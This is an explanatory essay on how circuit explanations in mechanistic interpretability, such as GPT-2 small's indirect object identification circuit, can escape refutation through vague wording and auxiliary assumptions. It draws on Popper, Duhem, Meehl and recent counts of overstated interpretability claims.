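# How vague circuit explanations and auxiliary assumptions escape refutation

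## Circuit explanations, causal tests and what it takes to refute one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights until its outputs are good, without anyone writing the procedure it follows, so researchers have to work out that procedure afterwards. They report many of their findings as circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. A circuit explanation states which components the circuit contains and what each one does.

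A circuit explanation can identify the right components of a network but misdescribe what they do, so evidence for the choice of components is not necessarily evidence for the description. Researchers check either one with causal tests, which change the network's internal activity and measure the effect on its output. When a test gives an unfavorable result, it is often unclear whether the explanation was wrong, whether it had actually predicted a different result, or whether the test was flawed.

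### The indirect object identification circuit

The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The expected next word is "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the sentence's indirect object, while John is its subject. One simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

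GPT-2 small splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, small units that fetch information from earlier tokens and write it in at a later one. A head "attends" to a token when it draws heavily on it. Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. The main work falls to three of the groups:

- Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that this name has occurred before, and where.
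- S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) act at the last token of the sentence. They attend to the second "John" and pass the signal on, which steers the Name Mover Heads away from both occurrences of "John".
- Name Mover Heads also act at the last token. They attend to the names in the sentence and copy to the output whichever name they attend to, by now mostly "Mary".

Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads provide the same signal about the repeated name by another route. Negative Name Mover Heads work against the right answer, and the paper offers only speculation about why. Backup Name Mover Heads take over the copying when an experimenter knocks out the regular Name Movers.

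That account is fairly specific. For most groups, it gives a place in the sentence, a token to attend to and an effect, and any of these could turn out to be false. This is one reason researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of GPT-2 small, uses IOI partly because earlier work on its circuit provided something to compare against.

### Ablation, activation patching and the metric

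Ablation removes a component's contribution. The experimenter runs the network but replaces the component's activation, the numbers it outputs on that input, with something uninformative, such as zero, an average, or a value from another input. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average value. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. If they had averaged over ordinary IOI sentences, the ablation would have preserved the information that some name is repeated, because every IOI sentence repeats a name.

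Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measures how the output changes. In the example *PatchLens* (2026) gives, "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again but overwrites one activation with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. If nothing changes, *PatchLens* concludes that the information was elsewhere. This doesn't quite follow, because the network may hold a second copy of the information that outweighs the patched one.

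The terms for patching and ablation overlap. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for patching. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, count zero ablation as a form of patching. The procedures overlap too, because patching in an activation from an input that lacks the relevant information amounts to an ablation. Wang and colleagues also used a narrower variant, path patching, which changes one head's effects only along chosen paths.

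Both procedures need a metric, a number that summarises the output. For IOI the usual one is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the model gives each candidate token before it converts scores into probabilities, and the metric subtracts one name's logit from the other's:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

A positive logit difference means that the model favours the right name. On a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" (e to the power 3.56). Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name beat the wrong one in 99.3% of them. The average probability of the right name was still only 49%, because the model also gave probability to other words, which the logit difference ignores. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* puts the model's accuracy on its own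 set of IOI prompts at 79.7%. These numbers need not conflict, since whether the model can do the task depends on what one counts as success.

For the paper's best-known result, the experimenters ablated every attention head outside the circuit and measured the logit difference again. It differed from the full model's by 0.46, or 13%, so the circuit alone kept 87% of the original performance. They call this faithfulness. It is evidence that the list of heads is right, but it doesn't test the jobs assigned to those heads, because the number would be the same whatever the jobs were. They tested the jobs with other experiments. To check that Name Mover Heads copy names, for instance, they computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head.

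### A claim has to forbid something

Results like these agree with the explanation, but this gives it little support if it would have agreed with any result. In the lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) asked what separates scientific theories from the rest. He answered that a good theory "forbids certain things to happen", and the more it forbids, the better. Confirmations are easy to find for anyone who looks for them. For Popper, they count only when the prediction was risky, meaning that someone without the theory would have expected an outcome that the theory rules out.

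In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make falsifiability part of the definition of a valid mechanistic explanation in interpretability. They add that a good explanation should be hard to vary, so that nobody can easily adjust it to fit data that contradict it.

The IOI paper contains one test that comes close to what Popper wanted. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating both names should hurt its performance, and steady performance would have counted against the explanation. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence that mentioned Mary again before the part where John gives something away. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, as a control, the error rate was 0.4%, so the mere presence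 of another sentence did not cause the drop in performance.

Still, the test put the explanation at only moderate risk of refutation. The paper acknowledges that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, and the test is evidence about the general strategy of detecting duplicates more than about any particular head. It also doesn't specify what a smaller drop would have meant.

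### The logic of a failed prediction

Suppose a circuit explanation does forbid something, and the forbidden thing happens. It would be natural to call the explanation refuted. The difficulty is that no circuit explanation predicts a test result by itself. Let H be the explanation and O the predicted result. To get from H to O one also needs auxiliary assumptions, A1 to An: everything else that must hold for the prediction to follow. The argument then runs:

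> If H and A1 and … and An are all true, then O occurs.
>
> O does not occur.
>
> Therefore at least one of H, A1, …, An is false.

The reasoning is valid, and the conclusion stops short of H.

Wang and colleagues met this problem when they tested whether their circuit was complete, meaning that it contained every component the model uses for the task. If it is complete, removing any subset of its heads should hurt the circuit and the full model about equally. The circuit passed this test for random subsets and for whole groups of heads. But a search that picked components one at a time to widen the gap found subsets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09 in logit difference, most of the original 3.56. The circuit may therefore lack components that matter. However, the prediction also depends on the assumptions that averaging out an odd mixture of heads removes only information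 about the names, that the 15 sentence templates elicit this one behaviour, and that the logit difference tracks it. The experiment cannot show whether the circuit or one of these assumptions is at fault. Wang and colleagues report the failure openly, note that most of these subsets made no obvious sense, and leave them to future work.

The general point predates neural networks, and *Holism a century ago* (Brenner, 1990) traces it to an 1894 article by the French physicist Pierre Duhem. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of his book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, Duhem argued that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone, only a whole group, so a failed prediction shows that the group contains an error but not where it is. One of his examples is F. E. Neumann's hypothesis that the vibrations in polarised light run parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener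 derived from this a pattern of light and dark bands, set up the experiment, and found no such bands. But Wiener had also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis by measuring brightness through potential energy instead, much as one could keep a circuit explanation after a failed causal test by blaming the metric.

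Duhem exempted physiology from his thesis, and his example was a physiologist who cuts a root of a spinal nerve to see which function disappears. This is perhaps the closest precursor of ablation. If his exemption holds, circuit explanations might be testable one at a time after all.

*The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* (Gillies, 1995) gives a good reason to set aside Duhem's exemption for physiology. It argues that Duhem was right to limit his thesis but wrong to limit it to physics. Some laws of physics can be tested alone, and physiology no doubt contains hypotheses that cannot. Circuit explanations cannot be tested alone either, because an ablation requires the experimenter to choose what replaces the missing activation, which sentences to average over, and which number to measure. Duhem's rule for physiologists is still worth keeping. An experimenter who sees an unexpected twitch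 may not attribute it to a secondary cause "unless some special experiment has given evidence of this cause".

W. V. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, went much further than Duhem. He wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may", provided one makes drastic enough changes elsewhere, and he included the statements of mathematics and logic. Philosophers often combine the two positions as the Duhem–Quine thesis. Gillies recognises that Duhem's thesis applies only to some hypotheses, each tested with a limited group of others, whereas Quine's applies to every statement and makes the group the whole of science. Duhem also thought that a scientist with what he called "good sense" will at some point stop defending a hypothesis that could still logically be kept, as Jean-Baptiste Biot did when he gave up the particle theory of light. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing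 of Hypotheses*, likewise denies that Duhem's argument implies that one can always save any hypothesis by adjustments elsewhere.

Only Duhem's thesis matters for circuits. A failed ablation casts doubt on a short list of assumptions about the ablation, the metric and the data, which can be written down and often checked. Quine's claim would also allow revising arithmetic, but nobody proposes doing that to save the Name Mover Heads explanation. Even if true, his claim protects every circuit explanation equally, so it can't help anyone tell good ones from bad ones.

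Blaming an assumption is not in itself a trick. In the 1840s, the planet Uranus strayed from the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. Adams and Leverrier kept the theory, dropped the assumption about the number of planets, and predicted where a new one should be. Observers found Neptune within a degree of the spot. Leverrier later tried the same with a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found the planet he proposed, and the anomaly remained unexplained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity. Gillies observes that the two anomalies looked much alike at first. Logic alone could not show whether the theory or an assumption was wrong in each case, though later work, such as *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004), treats blame as a matter of degree and uses probabilities to apportion it.

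Interpretability researchers do not always allow for this choice. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) advises that when a test invalidates a hypothesis, researchers must improve either how they divided the network into components or their account of what the components do. Both remedies place the fault in H and assume that the test was sound.

### Two ways to escape

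A circuit explanation can therefore survive a bad result in two ways. The first is that H rules out too little. If H is compatible with both O and its opposite, the first line of the argument above does not hold, and no experiment can test H. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates causal and mechanistic work as more falsifiable than some other interpretability research, but still only "weakly to moderately falsifiable". *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) is more critical. It gives "this circuit implements indirect-object identification" as an example of a claim that is meaningful but that a sceptic cannot distinguish from a story fitted to noise. It argues that without a numerical threshold fixed in advance, researchers can replace a failed claim with a weaker one without saying so.

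The other way to escape refutation is to blame a failed test on an assumption. This is easiest when nobody listed the assumptions beforehand. *Position* (2026), which calls for interpretability papers to disclose what their causal claims depend on, criticizes the IOI paper for that omission. The criticism is a little harsh on Wang and colleagues, who explained why they preferred averages to zeros and said that they left the network's other components, the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), untouched. But they presented these as choices of method and did not say how the conclusion would change if one of them were mistaken.

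Both routes were available in the later history of the IOI circuit. Shi and colleagues applied three deliberately strict tests to the circuit, and it failed all of them. The first required that the circuit and the full model be equally likely to perform better on a random input. The second required that the model's performance with the circuit removed be statistically independent of the full model's performance. The third required that the circuit contain no unnecessary connections.

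A defender can answer that Wang and colleagues claimed only that the circuit completes "the bulk" of the task, which is compatible with it falling short of the full model. A defender can also object to how the circuit was translated between the studies, because Shi and colleagues define a circuit by the connections between heads and MLPs, while Wang and colleagues defined it by heads at particular token positions. Both answers may be fair. Wang and colleagues require the gap between circuit and model to be "small" under ablation but don't say how small, so we can't tell from their wording whether the explanation has failed.

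## What a hedged circuit claim rules out

A reader can find out how much a circuit explanation claims by listing the test results that would contradict it. If the explanation uses "small" without defining it, the reader can't complete the list. A vague verb or adverb can cause the same problem and is easier to overlook.

This example, including the attention head and its measurements, is invented. A researcher studies subject-verb agreement in a language model. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model should prefer "are" to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. The researcher claims that head 8.3 (head 3 in layer 8) copies the subject's number, singular or plural, to the last word before the verb.

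This claim rules out many possible results. For example, a researcher could record the head's output on "The key to the cabinet" and patch it into a run on "The keys to the cabinet". If the patch left the probability of "are" relative to "is" unchanged, that would be evidence against the claim, though the test itself could be flawed.

### Four kinds of hedge

A hedge is wording that weakens a claim. It can weaken the stated confidence, the size of the effect, the component's role or the scope.

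"Head 8.3 may copy the subject's number" weakens only the confidence. The patching result that would contradict the plain claim contradicts this one as well, and the author simply has less to take back. Readers can even check stated confidence separately: if a researcher gives 70 percent to each of many claims, about 70 percent of them should hold up. (Sometimes "may" means "sometimes does", and then it is a hedge of scope.)

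Saying that head 8.3 "contributes to copying the subject's number", rather than that it copies the number, weakens the claim about the size of the head's effect. If patching the head shifts the model's preference by a hundredth of what the researcher expected, the result counts against the plain claim but is consistent with the hedged one.

The claim "Head 8.3 is involved in subject-verb agreement" leaves out what the head does. In the IOI circuit, the Name Mover Heads and the Negative Name Mover Heads have opposite effects, yet both are "involved in" the task. A head would also count as involved if removing it disrupted later layers for reasons unrelated to names. The claim about head 8.3 could still be true even if a test showed that the head never reads the subject.

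"Head 8.3 often copies the subject's number" and "agreement depends in part on head 8.3" narrow the original claim but leave open how many exceptions there are and which ones. An author can therefore count any sentence on which the head does nothing as an exception. The claim that the head copies the number whenever exactly one noun stands between subject and verb is also narrower than the original, but its limits are explicit, and a failure within them refutes it.

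Hedges of size, role and scope all shorten the list of forbidden results. A hedge of confidence leaves the list as it was.

### "Contributes to" as an existence claim

The phrase "contributes to" sounds like the report of a measurement, but its logical form is unusually weak. Write E(C; a, m, d) for the amount by which metric m falls on dataset d when ablation a removes component C. "C contributes to behaviour B" usually commits its author to no more than this:

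> There are an ablation a, a metric m and a dataset d for behaviour B such that E(C; a, m, d) > 0.

Suppose a test with zero ablation, the logit difference and 100 sentences finds no effect. This rules out only one combination of ablation a, metric m and dataset d, and there are always others to try. A single positive result would prove the claim, but refuting it would require showing that no combination gives a positive effect, which no finite series of experiments can do. "Is involved in" is an even weaker claim, because an effect in either direction is enough to prove it.

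The more combinations the researcher tries, the less a success means. If twenty independent tests each have a 5 percent chance of showing an effect by luck, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Tests on one model aren't independent, so the true figure would differ, but it would still rise with every attempt.

A claim with the combination filled in has a different form:

> For this ablation, this metric and this dataset, E(C; a, m, d) ≥ t.

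Here one result below t is a contradiction.

Most authors who write "contributes to" presumably mean that the effect is noticeable under an ordinary test, which is a stronger claim than the first version. A null result under such a test should then count against them, but a critic can't hold them to this because the wording doesn't say it.

Some papers state the weak reading explicitly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies why instructing a model not to use a word can backfire. It explains activation patching by the rule that a component is "causally involved" if replacing its activation changes behaviour. The rule gives no condition for denying involvement. The paper then interprets a rise in the forbidden word's probability as a sign that the patched layers promote the word, and a fall as a sign that they normally suppress it. Those more specific claims can be wrong, but the layers count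 as causally involved whether the probability rises or falls.

This weakness matters in practice when ablation methods disagree. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) describes attention heads that it compares to Bloom filters, data structures that check whether an item has occurred before. Removing such heads should hurt the processing of repeated tokens most. Under mean ablation, however, the damage was 3.7% larger for new tokens. Under zero ablation, it was 14.6% larger for repeated tokens, as expected, but the paper calls that method less principled and reports extreme variance among the control heads. It concludes that the heads "contribute to" processing both kinds of token, which it finds consistent with one head serving several roles at once. That may be true, but the phrase would have fitted the opposite result just as well, so the ablation hardly tests the comparison with Bloom filters.

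*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, handled a similar problem better. Mean ablation often failed to distinguish its groups of heads, so the paper relied on zero ablation instead. It treated large effects only as evidence that the heads are necessary "under complete removal", not as a faithful estimate of what they normally do. Choosing the ablation that gives clearer differences invites suspicion, but the claim specifies the ablation, so another researcher could repeat the test and refute the claim.

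The way a circuit is defined can make a claim as hard to refute as a vague verb does. *Criterion C1 — Falsifiability*, part of an online set of standards for circuit claims, gives the example of defining the subject-verb agreement circuit as whatever components score above chance in an intervention test. If a later experiment finds a missing component, the researcher adds it and the claim is true again.

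### Which wordings a 3 percent effect refutes

In the invented example, the researcher replaces head 8.3's activation with its average over the dataset. The average logit difference between the right verb form and the wrong one falls by 3 percent, from 3.00 to 2.91. Assume the fall is larger than the sampling error. Whether this result counts against the researcher's claim depends on how the researcher had worded it.

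| Wording | Results that would contradict it | Does a 3 percent fall refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Head 8.3 is involved in subject-verb agreement" | No effect in either direction under any ablation, metric or dataset | No |
| "Head 8.3 contributes to subject-verb agreement" | No helpful effect under any ablation, metric or dataset | No |
| "Removal lowers the logit difference on this dataset" | No change, or a rise, on this dataset | No |
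| "Removal lowers the logit difference by at least 20 percent on this dataset" | A fall of less than 20 percent, no change, or a rise, on this dataset | Yes |

The researcher could present the 3 percent result as confirming any of the first three wordings. The result counts against only the fourth, and even that wording can be defended, because "removal" could mean either mean ablation or zero ablation. The fourth wording also no longer mentions the subject's number, so a result above 20 percent would not have shown that the head copies anything. A complete version would have to name the type of ablation and state that the head copies the subject's number.

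A claim can also rule out more by predicting a pattern. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) rewrite a claim about feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one feature of the input, such as curves in an image. The first version claims that these neurons are "the foundation" of what a network does. They reject it because nobody could say what it would mean for the neurons not to be the foundation. The next version predicts only that such neurons exist. They call this weak because finding some gives little evidence about whether the network relies on them, and the prediction doesn't specify how many to expect by chance.

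The third version of the claim predicts that ablating the neurons lowers test accuracy. The strongest version predicts that, on inputs containing the feature, accuracy falls in proportion to how selective each neuron is. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, and predicts that removing those directions would do more damage. Neither of these two predictions gives a percentage, but a network in which every removal did a little damage would easily satisfy the third version and could still fail the strongest.

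### Whether everything in a network matters a little

Predicting a small effect is less risky where small effects are common. The psychologist Paul Meehl raised this problem for his own field. In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, Meehl (1990) says that everything in the social sciences correlates to some extent with everything else, which he calls the crud factor.

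Meehl's data came from a 1966 questionnaire given to 57,000 high-school seniors in Minnesota. He and his colleague David Lykken compared 15 variables in pairs, including the father's occupation, the number of siblings and religion. All 105 pairs showed a statistically significant relationship. For example, 83 percent of Baptist children and 68 percent of Lutheran children said they enjoyed dancing. Meehl insists that these are real differences and not sampling errors. He can think of several plausible explanations for some of them and none for others.

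He then worked out how this affects a weak theory. Suppose the average correlation in a field is 0.30. A psychologist picks two variables at random, guesses the direction of their relationship, and compares the high-scoring half of the subjects on the first variable with the low-scoring half. The two halves will differ by about 1.6 standard deviations on the first variable, and therefore by about 0.48 (1.6 × 0.30) on the second. With 37 people in each group, the typical size in the journals he looked at, a difference of 0.48 produces a statistically significant result about 64 percent of the time. The guessed direction is right half the time, so a theory that has nothing to do with the facts is confirmed about one time in three, where a reader would expect one in twenty.

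Meehl's remedy is for the theorist to commit to a minimum. If a theorist says that the correlation should be at least 0.35, a lower value is strong evidence against the theory, provided that the study had enough subjects to detect a correlation of 0.35. The fourth wording in the table likewise commits to a minimum for head 8.3.

Meehl did not extend the crud factor to pure experiments, although Lykken thought this too cautious. Psychological traits correlate because genes and upbringing affect many of them together. That reason does not apply to an ablation, which is an experiment where the researcher sets the head's activation directly.

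Small effects are common in networks because every attention head adds its output to the residual stream, a running sum that later components read and that determines the logits. Removing almost any head therefore changes the logits at least slightly, since an effect of zero would require the changes to cancel exactly. If "contributes" means any effect above zero, a large share of the heads in a model probably contribute to any given behaviour. The size of the typical effect matters more, and researchers have measured it.

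In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig removed each of the 96 self-attention heads in a translation model's encoder, one at a time. Only eight removals changed the quality score significantly, and four of those improved it. This seems to show the opposite of crud, but the score depends on the words the model outputs, so it stays the same when a removal changes the model's probabilities without changing the words it chooses.

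In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) tested GPT-2 small on a copying task. The model saw four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. It did so correctly 99.5% of the time, so accuracy was of little use as a metric. Huang used a finer measure, the log-probability of the correct word, and removed each of the 144 heads in turn. For the five heads with the largest effects on half of the examples, the average drop on the other half was 0.412 nats, which cuts the word's probability by about a third. For five heads drawn at random, the average drop was 0.029 nats, or about 3%. In 90% of the random draws, the average was between a gain of 0.033 nats and a drop of 0.113.

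Huang also ranked all 144 heads on each half of the examples, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.974. Noise would not produce such similar rankings, so many of the small effects must be real, at least on these artificial sequences. This is close to what Meehl found among the Minnesota students.

In newer models too, a few components have large effects and many have small ones. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) patched every head in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, and under 5% of the heads accounted for a disproportionate share of the effect on which tool the model chose. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), four components account for most of the effect and many others contribute modestly. *Representations in Motion* (2026) found that most heads have little or no effect on the model's answer when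 patched alone.

But the background level is not always low. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B. Performance fell by less than 3 percent on most tasks, but by about 6 percent on GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), with a standard deviation nearly as large. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) ablated each of the 32 heads in one layer of Gemma 4 31B on a task called cube-task1. Performance fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points per head, and by 16.7 even for the head chosen as a negative control. In the 16-head model of *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), no head mattered much early in training, but by the end all four heads in the first layer were critical.

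So networks have a crud factor, but its size varies with the model, the layer, the task and the metric. We can't interpret a 3 percent effect until someone has measured the effect of removing other heads. If removing any of the other heads in layer 8 typically reduced performance by 1 to 5 percent, the result for head 8.3 would be ordinary, and the researcher could just as truthfully say that its neighbours are "involved in" agreement. Researchers also need this measurement before they dismiss a small effect as crud. In *Crud (Re)Defined*, a review of how psychologists use Meehl's idea, Orben and Lakens complain that researchers often invoke it to discount small effects without understanding it well.

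An effect far above the background may still not be specific to the behaviour. When Huang removed the five top copying heads on an unrelated arithmetic task, the log-probability of the right answer also fell, by about 0.27 nats, roughly two thirds of the effect on copying. The difference between the tasks was not statistically significant, and it shrank in a larger rerun. On the existential reading, these heads contribute to arithmetic, although GPT-2 small got all 200 sums wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* lists this lack of specificity among the reasons many causal interpretations are hard to refute.

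### Filler terms and mechanism sketches

Stating a minimum effect fixes a claim that is vague about the size of an effect, but not one that leaves out what the part does. That claim needs a verb that describes an activity, and many verbs only appear to describe one. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, calls these verbs filler terms and gives the examples "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "cause", "produce", "process" and "represent". They indicate that a part does something without giving any detail about what it does.

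"Head 8.3 encodes the subject's number" could mean that a small classifier can recover the number from the head's output, or that some later component uses this information to choose the verb. The second reading rules out results that the first allows, such as a head whose output contains the number but has no effect on the verb. Huang ranks causal claims from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. A classifier's success supports only decodability, but many readers will take "encodes" to describe a mechanistic role.

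A filler term does no harm if the author can replace it with the details on request. Biologists can write that DNA "codes for" proteins because they know the process the phrase stands for. Craver lists "inhibit" as a filler term, but it is harmless in the name "S-Inhibition Heads" because Wang and colleagues specify whose attention these heads redirect, and away from what.

Craver uses the term "mechanism sketch" for an incomplete model of a mechanism. A sketch describes some of the parts and activities and leaves gaps, which the author may mark with a question mark or cover with a filler term. Gaps are not a defect in themselves, since few if any models describe a mechanism completely, and one that did would be too unwieldy to use.

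A sketch can also be very useful. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical pulse in the squid's giant nerve fibre. Researchers could derive many properties of nerve cells from the equations, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that the equations did not explain the pulse, because the two men did not know the mechanism that produced it. Later researchers gradually filled in that mechanism, which is how Craver thinks a sketch should develop.

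*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) discusses a comparable case in interpretability, the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on the image classifier InceptionV1. Olah's team first labelled neurons by the images that activated them most, and some seemed to detect curves. "Detects curves" could have remained a filler term, but the team used synthetic images to test a rival hypothesis, that the neurons respond to particular curved objects. The neurons responded to curves regardless of fill and colour. The team then traced how earlier layers build lines and combine them into curves, and one member used that account to set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand. Its responses closely resembled the original's.

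Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, one the account would probably have failed if it were false. The result shows that the account is detailed enough to build from, unlike any claim of the form "is involved in curve detection". But similar outputs show only that the described procedure is sufficient for curve detection, and the original network could still do it somewhat differently.

### When a sketch becomes an evasion

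The best argument for hedging is that researchers often don't know more than their hedged wording says. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) ablated a single attention head in each of two models. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.4% to 2.6% in one model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in the other. The paper drew no conclusion about whether these were reasoning heads, because it had compared the target with only three random heads in each model, and ablating one of those had lowered accuracy by 45 points. It also had not distinguished worse reasoning from garbled output. It said a proper test would need, among other things, 10 to 20 random heads from each band of layers.

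A precise claim can fail even when the explanation behind it is true, because the researcher may have had no good reason to choose a threshold such as "at least 20%". *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested the five heads in each model that most clearly behaved like induction heads, which look back to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Removing all five eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the models' gain from seeing a random sequence a second time. The claim that these heads support the behaviour would have failed a 20% threshold in at least one model, possibly because other heads do the same work. If a researcher doesn't know how much other heads can compensate, "contributes to" is more honest than a number.

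These reasons justify publishing a hedged claim but not treating it as well tested, because an honest hedge doesn't make the claim rule out more results. A paper can reasonably say that head 8.3 seems to be involved in agreement, that its role is unknown, and that a patching experiment on the subject's number comes next.

According to Craver, a filler term becomes a problem when people forget that it was provisional and are left with "an illusion of understanding". With circuits, this is often visible in the text. Suppose the researcher first claims that head 8.3 copies the subject's number, then gets the 3 percent result and changes the wording to "is involved in subject-verb agreement". The new sentence is true, and the change is acceptable if the researcher reports that the stronger claim failed. It becomes an evasion if the researcher presents the two claims as the same finding, or still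 concludes that head 8.3 explains how the model makes verbs agree. The researcher then defends the weak claim when a critic objects and relies on the strong one everywhere else.

The age of a sketch is a poorer guide to whether it is evasive. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations remained a sketch for years without misleading anyone, because they had said plainly what was missing. A week-old claim about head 8.3 can already be evasive if its author cannot name an experiment that would either show what the head does or lead them to withdraw the claim.

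## How published papers word their circuit claims

Head 8.3 is fictional, so it can't show how often real papers word their claims badly. In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos used case studies to argue that interpretability research lacked specific, falsifiable hypotheses. Researchers have since started counting badly worded claims. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, is the more detailed of two counts from 2026. It examines 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compares what each paper claims with what its method can show.

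### Association, intervention and counterfactual

This comparison used the causal ladder, a three-rung ranking of causal questions by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence from a lower rung can't by itself answer a question on a higher one.

The lowest rung is association, meaning that two things occur together. If a classifier can predict from head 8.3's output whether the subject is singular or plural, that is evidence of association.

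The second rung, intervention, concerns whether changing one thing changes another, and it includes ablation and activation patching. If patching head 8.3 moves the model from "are" towards "is" over a set of sentences, the researcher has shown the patch's average effect on those sentences.

The top rung is the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened in one particular case. For example, if a model has just written "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", a counterfactual question is whether it would have written "is" if head 8.3's activation had been different. Pearl answers such questions in three steps: infer from the actual run whatever else determined the output, change the one activation, and work out the new output with everything else held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching carries out only the second step, because the other two need a model of the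 hidden factors behind the run. This is debatable because an experimenter can rerun a network on exactly the same input, which a doctor can't do with a patient, so a patched run seems to answer the question about that sentence fairly directly.

The dispute matters less because the study's top rung covers much more than single cases. Under the codebook, the coders' written rules, that rung also includes any wording that describes what a component does or implies that it is necessary or unique.

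| Rung | Typical methods | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Training a classifier on activations, inspecting attention | "correlates with", "is decodable from", "activates on" |
| Intervention | Ablation, activation patching, steering | "causally affects", "influences", "mediates" |
| Counterfactual | Tests of necessity, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "computes", "performs", "the circuit" |

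Each claim's score is the number of rungs its wording is above its method. The claim that a head "encodes" the subject's number scores one if it is based on patching and two if it is based on a classifier.

### About half the claims exceed their evidence

One of the 186 claims came from conceptual analysis and had no method to score. Of the other 185, 99 (53.5%, 95% confidence interval 44% to 63%) were worded more strongly than their evidence supported, 76 by one rung and 23 by two. In 12 of the 99, the excess came only from a definite article or a conventional verb. If those 12 are not counted as overstated, the rate falls to 47.0%.

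Circuit-discovery papers had the highest rate of claims that exceeded the evidence, an average of 64% per paper across 16 papers, compared with 35% across the seven applied papers. These groups are small and the sample wasn't random, but the difference is plausible, because someone reporting whether a monitoring tool worked has little need to say what an attention head does.

The rate was 53.3% for claims in abstracts and 52.9% for claims elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the strong wording.

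These figures are closer to a measure of specificity than of vagueness. All the empirical claims rested on observational or interventional methods, so none had the evidence that the codebook requires for top-rung wording. Any ablation or patching result described with "computes" or "performs" therefore counted as excessive. "Head 8.3 copies the subject's number" would also count as excessive if only patching supported it, while "head 8.3 influences agreement" would pass, even though the first claim rules out many more results. A paper could therefore get a perfect score by never writing anything that a test could refute.

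Wording can thus be too strong for the evidence and still be easy to refute. One paper that the coders used as a worked example claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. Its methods did not support so strong a claim, but several groups had replicated its findings. Joshi and colleagues rightly ask readers not to cite their rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy, since they measured only the wording.

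### Language models as coders

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the main coding. People defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples and arranged for 43 claims to be checked against the original papers. Of these, 84% needed no correction. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then each coded all the claims separately with the same codebook.

The seven models agreed only moderately on the rung of the wording, which matters most. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.66 for the rung of the method but 0.56 for the rung of the wording, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set beforehand. All seven models assigned the same rung to the wording of only about a third of the claims.

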